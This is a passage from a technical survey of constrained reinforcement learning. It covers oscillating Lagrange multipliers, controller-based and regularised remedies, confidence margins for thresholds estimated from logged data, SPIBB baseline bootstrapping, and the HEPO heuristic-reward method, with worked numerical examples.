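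Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the known guarantees for primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier together, all bounded only signed violation. A method that alternates between a risky policy and an overcautious one could have zero signed violation and still be unsafe in every other episode. They attribute this limitation to the methods, which oscillate around the solution, rather than to loose proofs. The same cancellation affects the nominal return. A earns 5.14 more than the constrained optimum and each round of C earns 0.857 less, so the differences also add up to zero over the cycle.

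Signed violation is a suitable measure only if a later surplus can make up for an earlier shortfall. A company that cares about total saves per quarter can offset a bad Monday with a good Tuesday, so it should track signed violation. Müller and colleagues have vehicles in mind, where a careful lap can't undo an earlier crash.

### Averaging the policies, or never stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep all K policies and deploy a mixture that draws one at random. The mixture's guarded return is the average over the K policies, so the bound on signed violation applies to it. But as Lu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), practitioners normally deploy the last policy, which the bound doesn't cover.

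Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the dual update running after training. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice is optimal because it splits the time equally among the three places. The best multipliers for the two requirements are both 1, which makes the reward the same in every place. All policies therefore tie, including one that enters a region and never leaves.

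Their solution, state augmentation, makes λ part of the policy's input. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each value of λ. In use, it acts for a fixed number of steps, compares the rewards it collected with the thresholds, updates λ, and then follows the policy for the new λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average of each guarded reward then meets its threshold with probability one. The long-run nominal reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible distance between a guarded reward and its threshold. For the four policies, with B = 6 and η = 0.1, this bound is 1.8, although the actual loss is zero.

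The theorem requires a strictly feasible policy and an average reward in each period that is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average. Its guarantee also doesn't hold if someone stops the updates and keeps the current policy, which in the four-policy example would be A one time in seven. State augmentation therefore moves the cycle from training into live use. This is fine for a patrol, where only the share of time in each region matters. But a manager who adopted it would be planning for a return far below the baseline's in every seventh period.

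### Getting the last policy to converge

A method has last-iterate convergence if the nominal return of the latest policy approaches the constrained optimum and its shortfall on the guarded return approaches zero. The four-policy cycle does not converge in this sense because the best policy jumps when λ crosses 6/7. Regularisation removes the jump by adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices.

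The bonus has the same effect as the earlier KL penalty with a uniform distribution as the reference. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal λ is again 1.062. Starting from zero with a step of 0.1, λ goes to 0.60, 1.03 and 1.05, then closes about half the remaining distance to the optimum with each update. The guarded returns are 4.0, 5.7, 9.8 and 9.9, approaching 10 without overshooting.

However, the nominal return ends at 14.65 instead of 14.857. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the return less, but the guarded return is then about ten times as sensitive to λ, so a step of 0.1 overshoots and the swings return. Preventing them would require a step below about 0.036. The final policy also still chooses A in 11% of runs. Last-iterate convergence stops the swings between successive policies, but it does not remove the bad runs that a randomised policy allows by design.

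Müller and colleagues regularise the multiplier as well. Their update is

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ − η(g − b),

kept between zero and a cap, where τ is the strength of the regularisation. Between those limits, λ comes to rest where g = b − τλ, so the policy misses the threshold by τλ, or by about 0.1 if τ is 0.1 and λ is near 1. The strength τ therefore has to be small if the policy is to come close to the threshold. Müller and colleagues prove that the last policy converges with any number of constraints. They then combine the update with an exploration rule for unknown systems and prove that the positive-part violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average shortfall per episode therefore goes to zero, with no credit for surpluses. They present this as the first such result for a primal-dual method in an unknown system. It covers episodes of fixed length with few enough states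 to list, and it permits violations early on.

These guarantees can require a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues estimate that the convergence result of Müller and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ policy-gradient evaluations to bring both errors below ε, while their own method requires on the order of 1/ε³·⁵. For ε = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, that is ten billion evaluations compared with about 3,200. Lu and colleagues' method can also take several policy steps between changes in λ. With K steps, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two steps and approaches 2 as K grows. Their method also avoids an assumption behind most other results of this kind, that a run can start in every state. This assumption is implausible for a recommender, because it would mean that some visits begin with the user already bored by thirty clips.

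In a small test with two actions and one constraint, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while Lu and colleagues' method settled with no violation. Their algorithm's last step trains a policy from the initial one using the final λ, and the guarantee covers only that last policy.

### Optimistic updates

Another way to stop the oscillation is to change the gradient step. Suppose the policy is a mixture of A and C whose probabilities change a little at a time. A mixture with average guarded return g has a nominal return of 14.857 − (6/7)(g − 10), so the Lagrangian becomes

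L = 14.857 + (λ − 6/7)(g − 10).

Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 add 0.1 × (λ − 6/7) to g and 0.1 × (10 − g) to λ. Starting from g = 9.5 and λ = 6/7, g and λ circle the solution about once every 63 steps, and each circle is 37% wider than the last until the policy reaches the end of its range.

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with a guess at the next one, which is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. With this change, the circles in this example shrink by about 27% per turn instead of growing. *ReLOAD* (2023) applies optimistic updates to constrained reinforcement learning and proves that the policy and the multiplier converge together for any step size between 0 and ½. It also reports that training on the combined reward with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value did worse, as one would expect when several policies tie for the highest combined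 reward. Müller and colleagues caution that the proof is for a version of the algorithm whose updates nobody can compute efficiently, and Lu and colleagues note that the proof gives no convergence rate.

### Asking for more than the threshold

The analyst can also train against a stricter threshold, b + κ, and check the result against b. With κ = 1 in the four-policy example, the training threshold is 11. Picking A then raises λ by 0.7, and picking C leaves it unchanged. The solver picks A twice and C from then on, which ends the cycle but lowers nominal return by 0.857. With κ = 0.5, the cycle remains. The solver picks A once every 14 steps, and A still misses the original threshold by 6.

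A far smaller margin is enough if only the average has to meet the threshold. The signed total violation here is at most about 14.6, so a margin of 0.015 covers it over 1,000 updates. This reduces nominal return by about 0.013. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to get a policy with no violation and a nominal return within ε of the optimum. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation.

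Bai and colleagues average the occupancy measures from all the updates and convert the average into a single ordinary policy, which avoids storing a mixture of policies. Their algorithm needs a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. The "zero violation" in the paper's title refers to the final policy.

### Why learned policies overshoot

Control engineering has a standard explanation for the circling in the example with gradual steps. Apart from the stop at zero, λ is its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far, which engineers call integral control. A heater run this way would set its power by the total shortfall in temperature since it was switched on. That total is highest when the room reaches the target, so the heater is then at full power and the room gets too hot.

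The multiplier behaves in the same way. In the example, λ peaks at about 1.4 just as the guarded return recovers to 10, and the return then rises to about 10.5. λ falls while the return is above 10 and is lowest when the return drops back through 10. Stooke and colleagues observed this quarter-cycle lag in a simulated robot whose costs and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They add that, because the multiplier has to change more slowly than the policy, the policy may violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect.

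Their remedy in 2020 was the rule that runs most industrial controllers, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. In terms of the guarded return gₖ of the k-th policy, it sets

λₖ = max{0, K_P(b − gₖ) + K_I Σⱼ(b − gⱼ) + K_D(gₖ₋₁ − gₖ)},

where the sum runs over all policies up to the k-th. The first term responds to the present violation, the second to its history and the third to its latest change. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is essentially the plain dual update.

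The proportional term damps the swings because it disappears as soon as the policy is back at the threshold. With K_I = 0.1 and gradual steps of 0.1, setting K_P to 1 makes each swing about a fifth the size of the one before. With K_P = 2, the guarded return crosses the threshold at most once and then settles. The derivative term is less predictable. Stooke and colleagues show that it weakens both the damping and the force that corrects violations, and that it uses the curvature of the constraint to anticipate changes, which can make training unstable.

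No such controller can end the original cycle of A and C. The integral term keeps changing as long as the guarded return differs from 10, and none of the policies the solver can pick has a return of 10. PID control helps when the policy changes gradually, as neural network policies usually do. Even then, Spoor and colleagues found mixed results in their tests.

### Active disturbance rejection

Zhang and colleagues borrowed a more elaborate controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It makes two changes. The first is a moving target. Instead of demanding the cost limit at once, ADRC starts from the current cost and lowers the target smoothly. If the cost starts at 100 and isn't changing, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target after t updates is

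25 + 75 × (1 + 0.1t) × e^(−0.1t),

which is 80 after ten updates, 55 after twenty and 28 after fifty. ADRC thus permits violation early on, to avoid the panic that drives λ too high.

The other change is an estimate of the "disturbance", meaning everything that moves the cost apart from the multiplier, including noise and the policy's own learning. The controller subtracts this estimate's effect. When Zhang and colleagues work out the algebra, the result is a PID rule applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target, plus a term for the target's acceleration. Three numbers determine its gains, and the program sets one of them from observed costs. (The printed model has a higher multiplier pushing the cost up, but the final rule has the right sign.)

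The rule was tested on robots in OmniSafe's simulators, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per setting. The table shows results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

| Task | Violation rate: plain | PID | ADRC | Average cost: plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
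| CarButton | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 84.1 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 33.5 | 31.2 | 18.9 |
| RacecarGoal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 54.2 | 49.0 | 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 35.5 | 49.7 | 29.4 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate on all four tasks, while PID had a higher rate than the plain update on two of them. The rates vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 to 19 points on CarButton, where a simulated car has to press the right button and avoid hazards. Even ADRC exceeded the cost limit in half of its training episodes on that task. Its average cost was also over the limit, so its signed violation was positive too.

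A violation rate near 50% can occur even when a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit of 25, because costs vary from episode to episode. On RacecarCircle, the plain update with the TD3 algorithm had an average cost of 24.95 and a violation rate of 49.4%. The signed violation was close to zero, and these figures don't reveal whether the policy was oscillating or the episodes were noisy. Part of ADRC's advantage may come from keeping the average cost further below the limit, which makes violations less frequent. On CarCircle its average cost was 18.9, about a quarter below the limit.

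Both changes reduce violations. On RacecarGoal, the full method had a violation rate of 33%, compared with 65% without the moving target and 54% without the disturbance estimate. ADRC still needs tuning, though. Setting one of its gains to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on the same task gave rates of 70%, 33% and 20%, all below the plain update's 84%.

The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the controller. On CarButton, TD3 and a similar algorithm, DDPG, exceeded the limit in about 99% or more of episodes under all three rules. The results for these two algorithms call for some caution because the paper's tables disagree. One table lists under CarPush the same figures that another lists under CarGoal, with the labels for PID and the plain update swapped. The PPO figures don't have this problem.

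### The augmented Lagrangian

An older way to damp the swings is to add a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian itself. For a single constraint, the augmented Lagrangian is

f(π) − [max(0, λ + ρ(b − g(π)))² − λ²]/(2ρ),

where ρ > 0 is the penalty factor, and the multiplier update is λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(b − g)). When a program follows the gradient of this expression, the weight on the guarded return is λ + ρ(b − g), or zero if that is negative. The weight combines the accumulated violations with the present one, so the method acts like a controller with a proportional and an integral term. Stooke and colleagues point out the similarity and prefer their own rule because it leaves the Lagrangian unchanged.

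With mixtures allowed and ρ = 1, the four-policy example needs only one update. At λ = 0, the best mixture has a guarded return of 9.143, a shortfall of 0.857. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, the choice would have been policy A, with a shortfall of 6. The update sets λ to 0.857 (exactly 6/7), and the next mixture has a guarded return of exactly 10.

The result is even better if the manager rules out mixtures. At λ = 0 and ρ = 1, A scores 20 − 6²/2 = 2, while E, C and D meet the threshold and keep their nominal returns of 14.5, 14 and 11. The method picks E, the best permitted single policy, which no multiplier could select in the ordinary Lagrangian. λ stays at zero, so no policy ever violates the constraint. But the square of an expected return isn't a sum of rewards, so the analyst can't give the penalty to a standard solver as an ordinary reward. Gradient training can also stop at a worse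 policy.

In their work on the multiplier network, Zhang and colleagues combined this penalty with a separate λ for each state. If the overall size of the violations exceeds 1/ρ after a multiplier update, their program raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

They prove that the multipliers converge to an optimum and that any limit of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes exact optimisation at each step, a concave nominal return and convex constraint costs. They admit that they assume convexity to guarantee a solution. This assumption fails even in the two-state system from the last section. If the policy's action is the probability q of trying to leave, the nominal return is 4/(2 + q), which is convex in q.

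The experiments used eight tasks with simulated robots and five runs each, and compared methods built on the same learning algorithm, along with a few others. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both produced large swings. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian method reduced the swings but often lowered return. The new method had the best overall balance of return and cost in the last tenth of training. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its regression step with ordinary gradient steps on the network, the swings got worse, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement. They reported only curves and normalised averages, so it is hard to say how many violations the method prevented during training.

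### Simulators and live systems

All training in these experiments took place in simulators, where a violation harms nobody. An analyst who trains in a simulator and deploys one policy can ignore violations during training and check that policy before she deploys it. The swings still cause trouble because training may stop on a bad policy, but she can save several policies and choose among them.

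Someone who learns on live users has no such freedom, because each policy the update produces affects real people. Most of the guarantees are of no use to them:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all trained policies | The average over the draw | Any single policy, and training |
| Conservative threshold (Bai and colleagues) | The averaged policy at the end | Training |
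| Regularised updates (Lu and colleagues) | The final policy, to within ε | Training |
| Optimistic updates (*ReLOAD*) | The policy in the limit | Training, and how long it takes |
| Augmented Lagrangian network (Zhang and colleagues) | The policy in the limit, under convexity | Training |
| State augmentation (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues) | The long-run average in live use | Any single period |
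| Regularised online learning (Müller and colleagues) | The average shortfall over many live episodes | Early episodes |

The results from robot simulators may not carry over to industry either. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine test problems from industrial planning, such as scheduling chemical batches, running power stations and managing stock, and ran several of OmniSafe's algorithms on them. Some tasks were manageable, but others exposed basic limitations of the methods. In a real plant or power grid, constraint violations like these could overload a network or push a process outside its safe range.

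Some of these limits don't need a multiplier. In the batch-scheduling problems, the program reduces any order that exceeds the available stock to a feasible size before carrying it out, and adds a penalty for the difference. A live system can do the same, because it can check each order against the stock. A requirement to match a baseline can't be enforced this way, because the return builds up over a whole run and no single action breaks the rule. A live learner would instead need to meet the goal stated by Stooke and colleagues, which is to maximise the return of the latest policy while every policy up to and including it meets the threshold. Their controller is designed for this goal but doesn't guarantee it. Even if a live learner starts with the baseline and a high λ, the first change to the policy carries some risk.

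## Thresholds estimated from data

Before deployment, data from the real system give only an estimate of a policy's guarded return, but the Lagrangian uses that estimate as if it were exact. By complementary slackness, a positive multiplier puts the estimate at the threshold set by the baseline. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the true return is below that threshold about half the time, even when the Lagrangian problem is solved perfectly. Collecting more data reduces the size of the shortfall but doesn't make it less likely.

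### Choosing and estimating on the same data

Even odds are optimistic if the analyst also used the data to choose the policy. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true guarded return of 9, one unit below the baseline. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error (the typical size of an error) of 1. Each estimate has a 16% chance of reaching 10. The chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or 97%, and the highest estimate averages 10.87. An analyst who deploys whichever candidate clears the threshold will therefore nearly always deploy a policy that is worse than the baseline.

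Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Similar policies tend to have similar errors, which weakens the effect, but training compares far more than twenty policies. In Laroche and colleagues' five-by-five grid, the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large datasets held only one or two records of them. Lucky outcomes in those records could determine which policy had the highest estimated return. Policies chosen to maximise that estimate beat the baseline on average but did much worse in the worst 1% of datasets.

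### What a margin costs

An obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. For 95% one-sided confidence, the estimate has to exceed the baseline's return by 1.645 standard errors. Suppose the guarded returns in the four-policy example are estimates, and that every policy and mixture has the same standard error:

| Standard error | Threshold with margin | Multiplier | Best nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|
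| 0 | 10 | 0.857 | 14.86 |
| 0.5 | 10.82 | 0.857 | 14.15 |
| 1 | 11.645 | 3 | 12.07 |
| 2 | 13.29 | none | baseline stays |

With a standard error of 1, the solution uses C in 35.5% of runs and D in the rest, and the extra confidence lowers the nominal return by 2.79 units. Once the standard error exceeds 1.22, even D fails to meet the requirement, so the manager keeps the baseline.

The multiplier also helps to estimate how much return more data would gain. When the multiplier is 3, cutting the standard error by 0.1 lowers the threshold by 0.16 and raises the nominal return by about half a unit. Halving the standard error from 1 to 0.5 raises the nominal return by 2.09 units but takes four times as many records.

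This margin is enough for one policy fixed in advance. A policy just below the baseline has a 5% chance of clearing the threshold. With twenty such policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one clears it is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the candidates. With twenty candidates, the margin grows to 2.81 standard errors and the threshold to 12.81, which no policy in the example reaches.

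The standard error also varies between policies. A common way to evaluate a new policy on the baseline's logs is importance sampling, which multiplies each logged return by a weight, the probability of the logged actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the baseline. If the new policy is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of the ten actions in a run, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and can dominate the average. Policies that differ a lot from the baseline therefore need the largest margins. Laroche and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of a run.

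### Error in the baseline's own return

The baseline's return of 10 may be an estimate too. If it has a standard error of 1 and comes from separate data, the difference between the two returns has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.41. The threshold then rises to 12.33, and again no policy qualifies.

Estimating both returns from the same data can help a lot. If the logs come from a month with unusually keen users, both estimates are too high and much of the error cancels in the difference. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference is √(2 − 2ρ). At ρ = 0.8 this is 0.63, the threshold is 11.04, and the best nominal return is 13.88. The analyst would get only 12.07 if she knew the baseline's return exactly and compared it with a separate estimate for the new policy.

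With importance sampling on the baseline's logs, each run contributes (w − 1) times its return to the estimated difference, where w is the probability of the logged actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the baseline. If the two probabilities are equal, w is 1 and the run adds no noise. *Δ-OPE* (2024) recommends estimating the difference directly for this reason, and shows that maximising a lower bound on it favours policies whose returns vary together with those of the production policy. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the idea to decisions over many steps by estimating how a policy's visits to each state differ from those of a reference policy.

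### Held-out tests

Thomas and colleagues avoid the selection problem by separating the search from the test. They use a fifth of the logged runs to choose a single candidate policy, then compute a lower confidence bound on its return from the rest. They accept the candidate only if the bound reaches the threshold. Because the search doesn't use the test data, the chance of accepting a policy whose return is below the threshold is at most δ, however badly the search goes. The same guarantee would hold if the search used a Lagrangian.

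A candidate needs a surplus to have a good chance of passing, though. In the four-policy example, with a standard error of 1 in the test, the original mixture of A and C passes 5% of the time, C 26% and D 64%. Training with a margin is therefore still useful because it makes the candidate more likely to pass, even though the guarantee no longer depends on it.

How well the test works depends on how its confidence bound is computed. Thomas and colleagues tried three methods on samples from a skewed distribution, with a permitted error rate of 5%. A concentration inequality, which assumes nothing about the distribution's shape except a lower limit of zero, was so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 trials. Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, had an error rate that started below 5% and approached it as the samples grew. A bootstrap, which resamples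 the data to estimate the spread of the average, stayed near 5% throughout. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the bootstrap could support an improvement with as few as 50 runs. When the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, the concentration inequality needed 900 runs, or 400 when cross-validation limited overfitting in the search. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6% on that task, and none occurred in the other two problems.

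In these experiments the threshold was an estimate of the baseline's return, and the guarantee applies to that estimate. If the baseline really earns 10 but the estimate is 9.5, a policy that earns 9.6 can pass without violating the guarantee, even though it is worse than the baseline. The guarantee also assumes that future users resemble past ones. The chance of accepting at least one bad policy grows with repeated releases. The published paper put this chance at no more than 2δ over k rounds, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the risk over five releases could be as high as 25%.

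Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined a held-out test with a Lagrangian to train small language models. One learned model scores answers for helpfulness and another for harm, and the average harm score must not exceed a limit τ. During training, the constraint applies to the average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which they inflate to allow for the many comparisons. The finished model must then pass a t-test on new prompts.

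They compared this with an earlier Lagrangian method that has neither the margin nor the test. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. This was a single trial at each limit. In a separate experiment with a limit of 0 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 trials produced a model over the limit. That is only just enough evidence, since a true failure rate of 9.5% would give the same result one time in twenty. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show the test catching a bad model. And the guarantee covers the harm model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. (The printed algorithm compares the average score with zero instead of τ, which is too lenient when τ is negative.)

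*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises a different limitation, that methods of this kind can certify a policy they return but can't regulate one that somebody else has trained. It calls these methods' high-probability bounds conservative, but says they also protect against the worst outcomes.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues, restricts the new policy action by action, whereas a held-out test accepts or rejects the whole policy. The analyst sets a minimum number of records, N. If the logs contain fewer than N records of an action in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the action with the highest estimated return among those with at least N records.

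Suppose the baseline shows three clips with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the logs have hundreds of records of the first two but only four of the third. The new policy keeps the third clip at 0.2 and gives 0.8 to the better of the other two, so four records that happen to look good can't make the third clip more common. This method needs no multiplier, and the computation is about as fast as ordinary planning in the simulator.

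With probability 1 − δ, the new policy's real return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)] − (estimated gain over the baseline).

V is the largest possible return, and |X| and |A| are again the numbers of states and actions. For the five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.95, N = 20 and 90% confidence, the first term is about 126, although no policy can earn more than 1. N would have to be about eight million to reduce the term to 0.2, which is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes a tighter bound as the best known, but even with that bound N would have to be about three million.

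The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the method works at the values of N used in practice, but the experiments are encouraging. Laroche and colleagues repeated each test on 100,000 random datasets. With N = 20, SPIBB stayed safe on the grid even in the worst 1% of datasets, and on large datasets it came close to the optimum. On random problems with a strong baseline, it was the only method whose worst results stayed acceptable, though some still fell short of the baseline. A variant that is also allowed to lower the probability of actions with little data has no guarantee, but did better in most tests. It lost its lead when a random policy had collected the data, because it benefits from the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions.

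The same researchers built a neural-network version that replaces exact counts with a measure of how many similar records exist. On a simulated helicopter, ordinary training did worse than the baseline, while this version with N of 8 or more beat it even in the worst tenth of runs. The proof applies only when states are listed in a table, and Delgrange and colleagues note that the standard methods don't account for learned representations.

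Engelen and colleagues need less data because they pool records. On a slippery grid, the unknown probability of slipping may be the same on every square, so ten records from each of 40 squares can count as 400 records of the same event. In their experiments, pooling records and discarding actions that no optimal policy would take reduced the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. Pooling requires the analyst to know in advance which probabilities are equal.

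Copying the baseline is also only as safe as the baseline itself, so *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes risky actions before SPIBB starts. The method puts an interval around each transition probability and computes each action's worst-case chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. It then forbids actions for which this chance is too low. On four test problems, this usually improved both average and worst-case returns, especially with little data. The method requires a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible.

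### Several objectives

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to at least match the baseline on each of several returns. The user also gives each return a weight, and the method maximises the weighted sum among the policies that meet this requirement. A badly chosen weight can make the method miss a possible improvement, but it shouldn't push any return below the baseline's.

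One version limits how far the policy may move from the baseline, with tighter limits for rarely recorded actions, and requires that no estimated return fall below the baseline's in any state. A loss in one state therefore can't be offset by a gain in another, as it could under a constraint on the overall average. With probability 1 − δ, each return is at most εV/(1 − γ) below the baseline's, where ε is the permitted movement. With γ = 0.99, even an ε of 0.01 allows a shortfall of V, the largest possible return, so this bound is also uninformative in practice. The other version tests each of the d returns on held-out data at level δ/d.

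On 100 random grids with pits, both versions kept the failure rate below the permitted 10%. Maximising the weighted sum without constraints often failed, regardless of the amount of data. Adding constraints but ignoring estimation error often failed when data were scarce.

They also used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One return measured survival and the other penalised treatments that doctors rarely gave. The results are estimates from these past records, since nobody treated patients with the learned policies.

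| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (baseline) | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Survival only, no constraints | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| Survival only, with SPIBB constraints | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Equal weights, with SPIBB constraints | 86.77 | 2.53 |

The unconstrained score of 97.68 is suspect. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but a policy trained on survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states. The constraints removed nearly all of the apparent gain. But the policy in the last row also meets both constraints and has a much higher estimated survival return than the policy in the row above. So the search for the best survival return stopped well short of the constrained optimum, and the choice of weights still mattered a lot.

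The guarantees of these methods differ in kind:

| Method | What holds with probability 1 − δ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the threshold | A policy fixed in advance reaches the baseline's return | Fails after a search on the same data |
| Held-out test (Thomas and colleagues) | An accepted policy reaches the stated threshold | May accept nothing, and risk adds up over releases |
| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | The new policy is at most ζ below the baseline | ζ is enormous at practical record counts |
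| Multi-objective SPIBB (Satija and colleagues) | No return is more than a set amount below the baseline | The set amount can exceed any possible return |
| Shield | Permitted actions leave a sufficient chance of avoiding unsafe states | Does not bound the return |

In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) combine a fallback with a held-out test for single decisions between two treatments. Their method looks for policies that seem nearly as good as the best one and leaves the cases on which they disagree to the baseline. A bonus for abstaining controls how many cases are left to the baseline. They try five bonuses and use held-out data to test each resulting policy's estimated difference from the baseline. A Bonferroni correction for the five tests raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.33 standard errors.

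In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method accepted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 1,000 records or more, it improved on the baseline more often, and by a larger margin, than two versions of Thomas and colleagues' test. With 500 records or fewer, skipping the abstentions and testing only the policy with the highest estimated return worked better.

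## Experiments with a trained policy as the baseline

In most of the cases so far, the baseline was a policy already in use. Researchers sometimes train a baseline just to set a threshold for another policy. They may train the two policies at the same time. In work on language models, the baseline can be the model before its latest round of training.

### HEPO and its two rewards

Lee and colleagues, whose work on robots came up in the first section, call their method heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO). Suppose a robot arm has to open a cabinet. The task reward r is 1 when the cabinet is open and 0 otherwise, and a heuristic reward h guides the arm early in training, for example by rewarding it for moving the hand towards the handle. Write J(π) for a policy's task return and H(π) for its heuristic return, and let π_H be a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. HEPO's problem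 is

maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H).

The nominal return f is J + H, the guarded return g is J, and the threshold b is J(π_H). Both returns come from the same simulator, so for a fixed multiplier the Lagrangian reduces to a single reward for each step,

(1 + λ)r + h.

(Lee and colleagues write α for the multiplier.)

The multiplier λ starts at 0 and can't go below it, so the weight on the task reward, 1 + λ, never falls below 1. HEPO therefore can't increase the relative weight of a good heuristic whose values are tiny next to the task reward. A larger λ shrinks the influence of a bad heuristic but doesn't remove it, and even at λ = 9 the heuristic has one eleventh of the total weight.

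HEPO updates λ using the difference J(π) − J(π_H), which it estimates from advantages. Let V(s) be π_H's expected task return from state s. The advantage of an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′ is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is the discount factor. When the discounted advantages along a run of π are added up, the intermediate values of V cancel, leaving the run's return minus V at the starting state. For example, if π_H's expected return from the start is 10 and the discounted advantages add up to 0.7, the run returned 10.7. The average of this sum over many runs is therefore J(π) − J(π_H).

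The same calculation works in the other direction, with runs of π_H and advantages measured against π. HEPO computes both estimates, D₁ and D₂, and sets

λ ← max{0, λ − (η/2)(D₁ + D₂)},

with a step size η of 0.01. The raw estimates tended to make λ blow up, so the program uses the median of the last eight and a standard optimiser that smooths the steps.

Lee and colleagues don't train π_H in advance, because that would take extra data. In each round, π collects half of the runs and π_H the other half. Both policies then learn from all the runs, with a correction for actions that the other policy chose. This takes no more data than training one policy, but the computer has to store two policies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule the method out for large language models.

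### Results on 29 tasks and with amateur rewards

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator, including walking robots and drones, and on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as opening a bottle or using scissors. Each task came with a heuristic reward that experts had tuned heavily. They mainly compared HEPO with PPO trained on that heuristic alone, and ran each method five times per task.

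A HEPO run had a higher task return than a heuristic-only run in 62% of comparisons, and the confidence interval lay above 50%. HEPO also had the highest average over the middle half of the runs. Training on the equally weighted sum of the task and heuristic rewards, with no constraint, did slightly worse than training on the heuristic alone, and training on the task reward alone did worse still.

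HEPO failed to beat the heuristic policy in at least 38% of comparisons, which is a modest result for a method whose purpose is to beat it. The heuristic policy in these comparisons was trained separately, with all of its own data, and was not the π_H that set HEPO's threshold, so the comparisons don't show how often HEPO satisfied its own constraint.

In the second study, Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the heuristic is poor. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each had a short time to write a heuristic reward for the cabinet task and refine it after watching the trained robot. Half used HEPO to train the robot during this stage and half used PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained both methods on all twelve rewards. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is PPO with the experts' reward, HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO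 0.44, again over the middle half of the runs. HEPO was clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

Two of the students had put the wrong sign on a distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO can recover from some mistakes of this kind because, unlike the heuristic-only learner, it also receives the task reward. However, the study didn't test the plain sum of the two rewards, so its results don't separate the effect of the constraint from that of adding the task reward. The quality of the heuristic still mattered a lot, since the two methods' average results had a correlation of 0.9 across the twelve rewards.

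### What the constraint does under exact training

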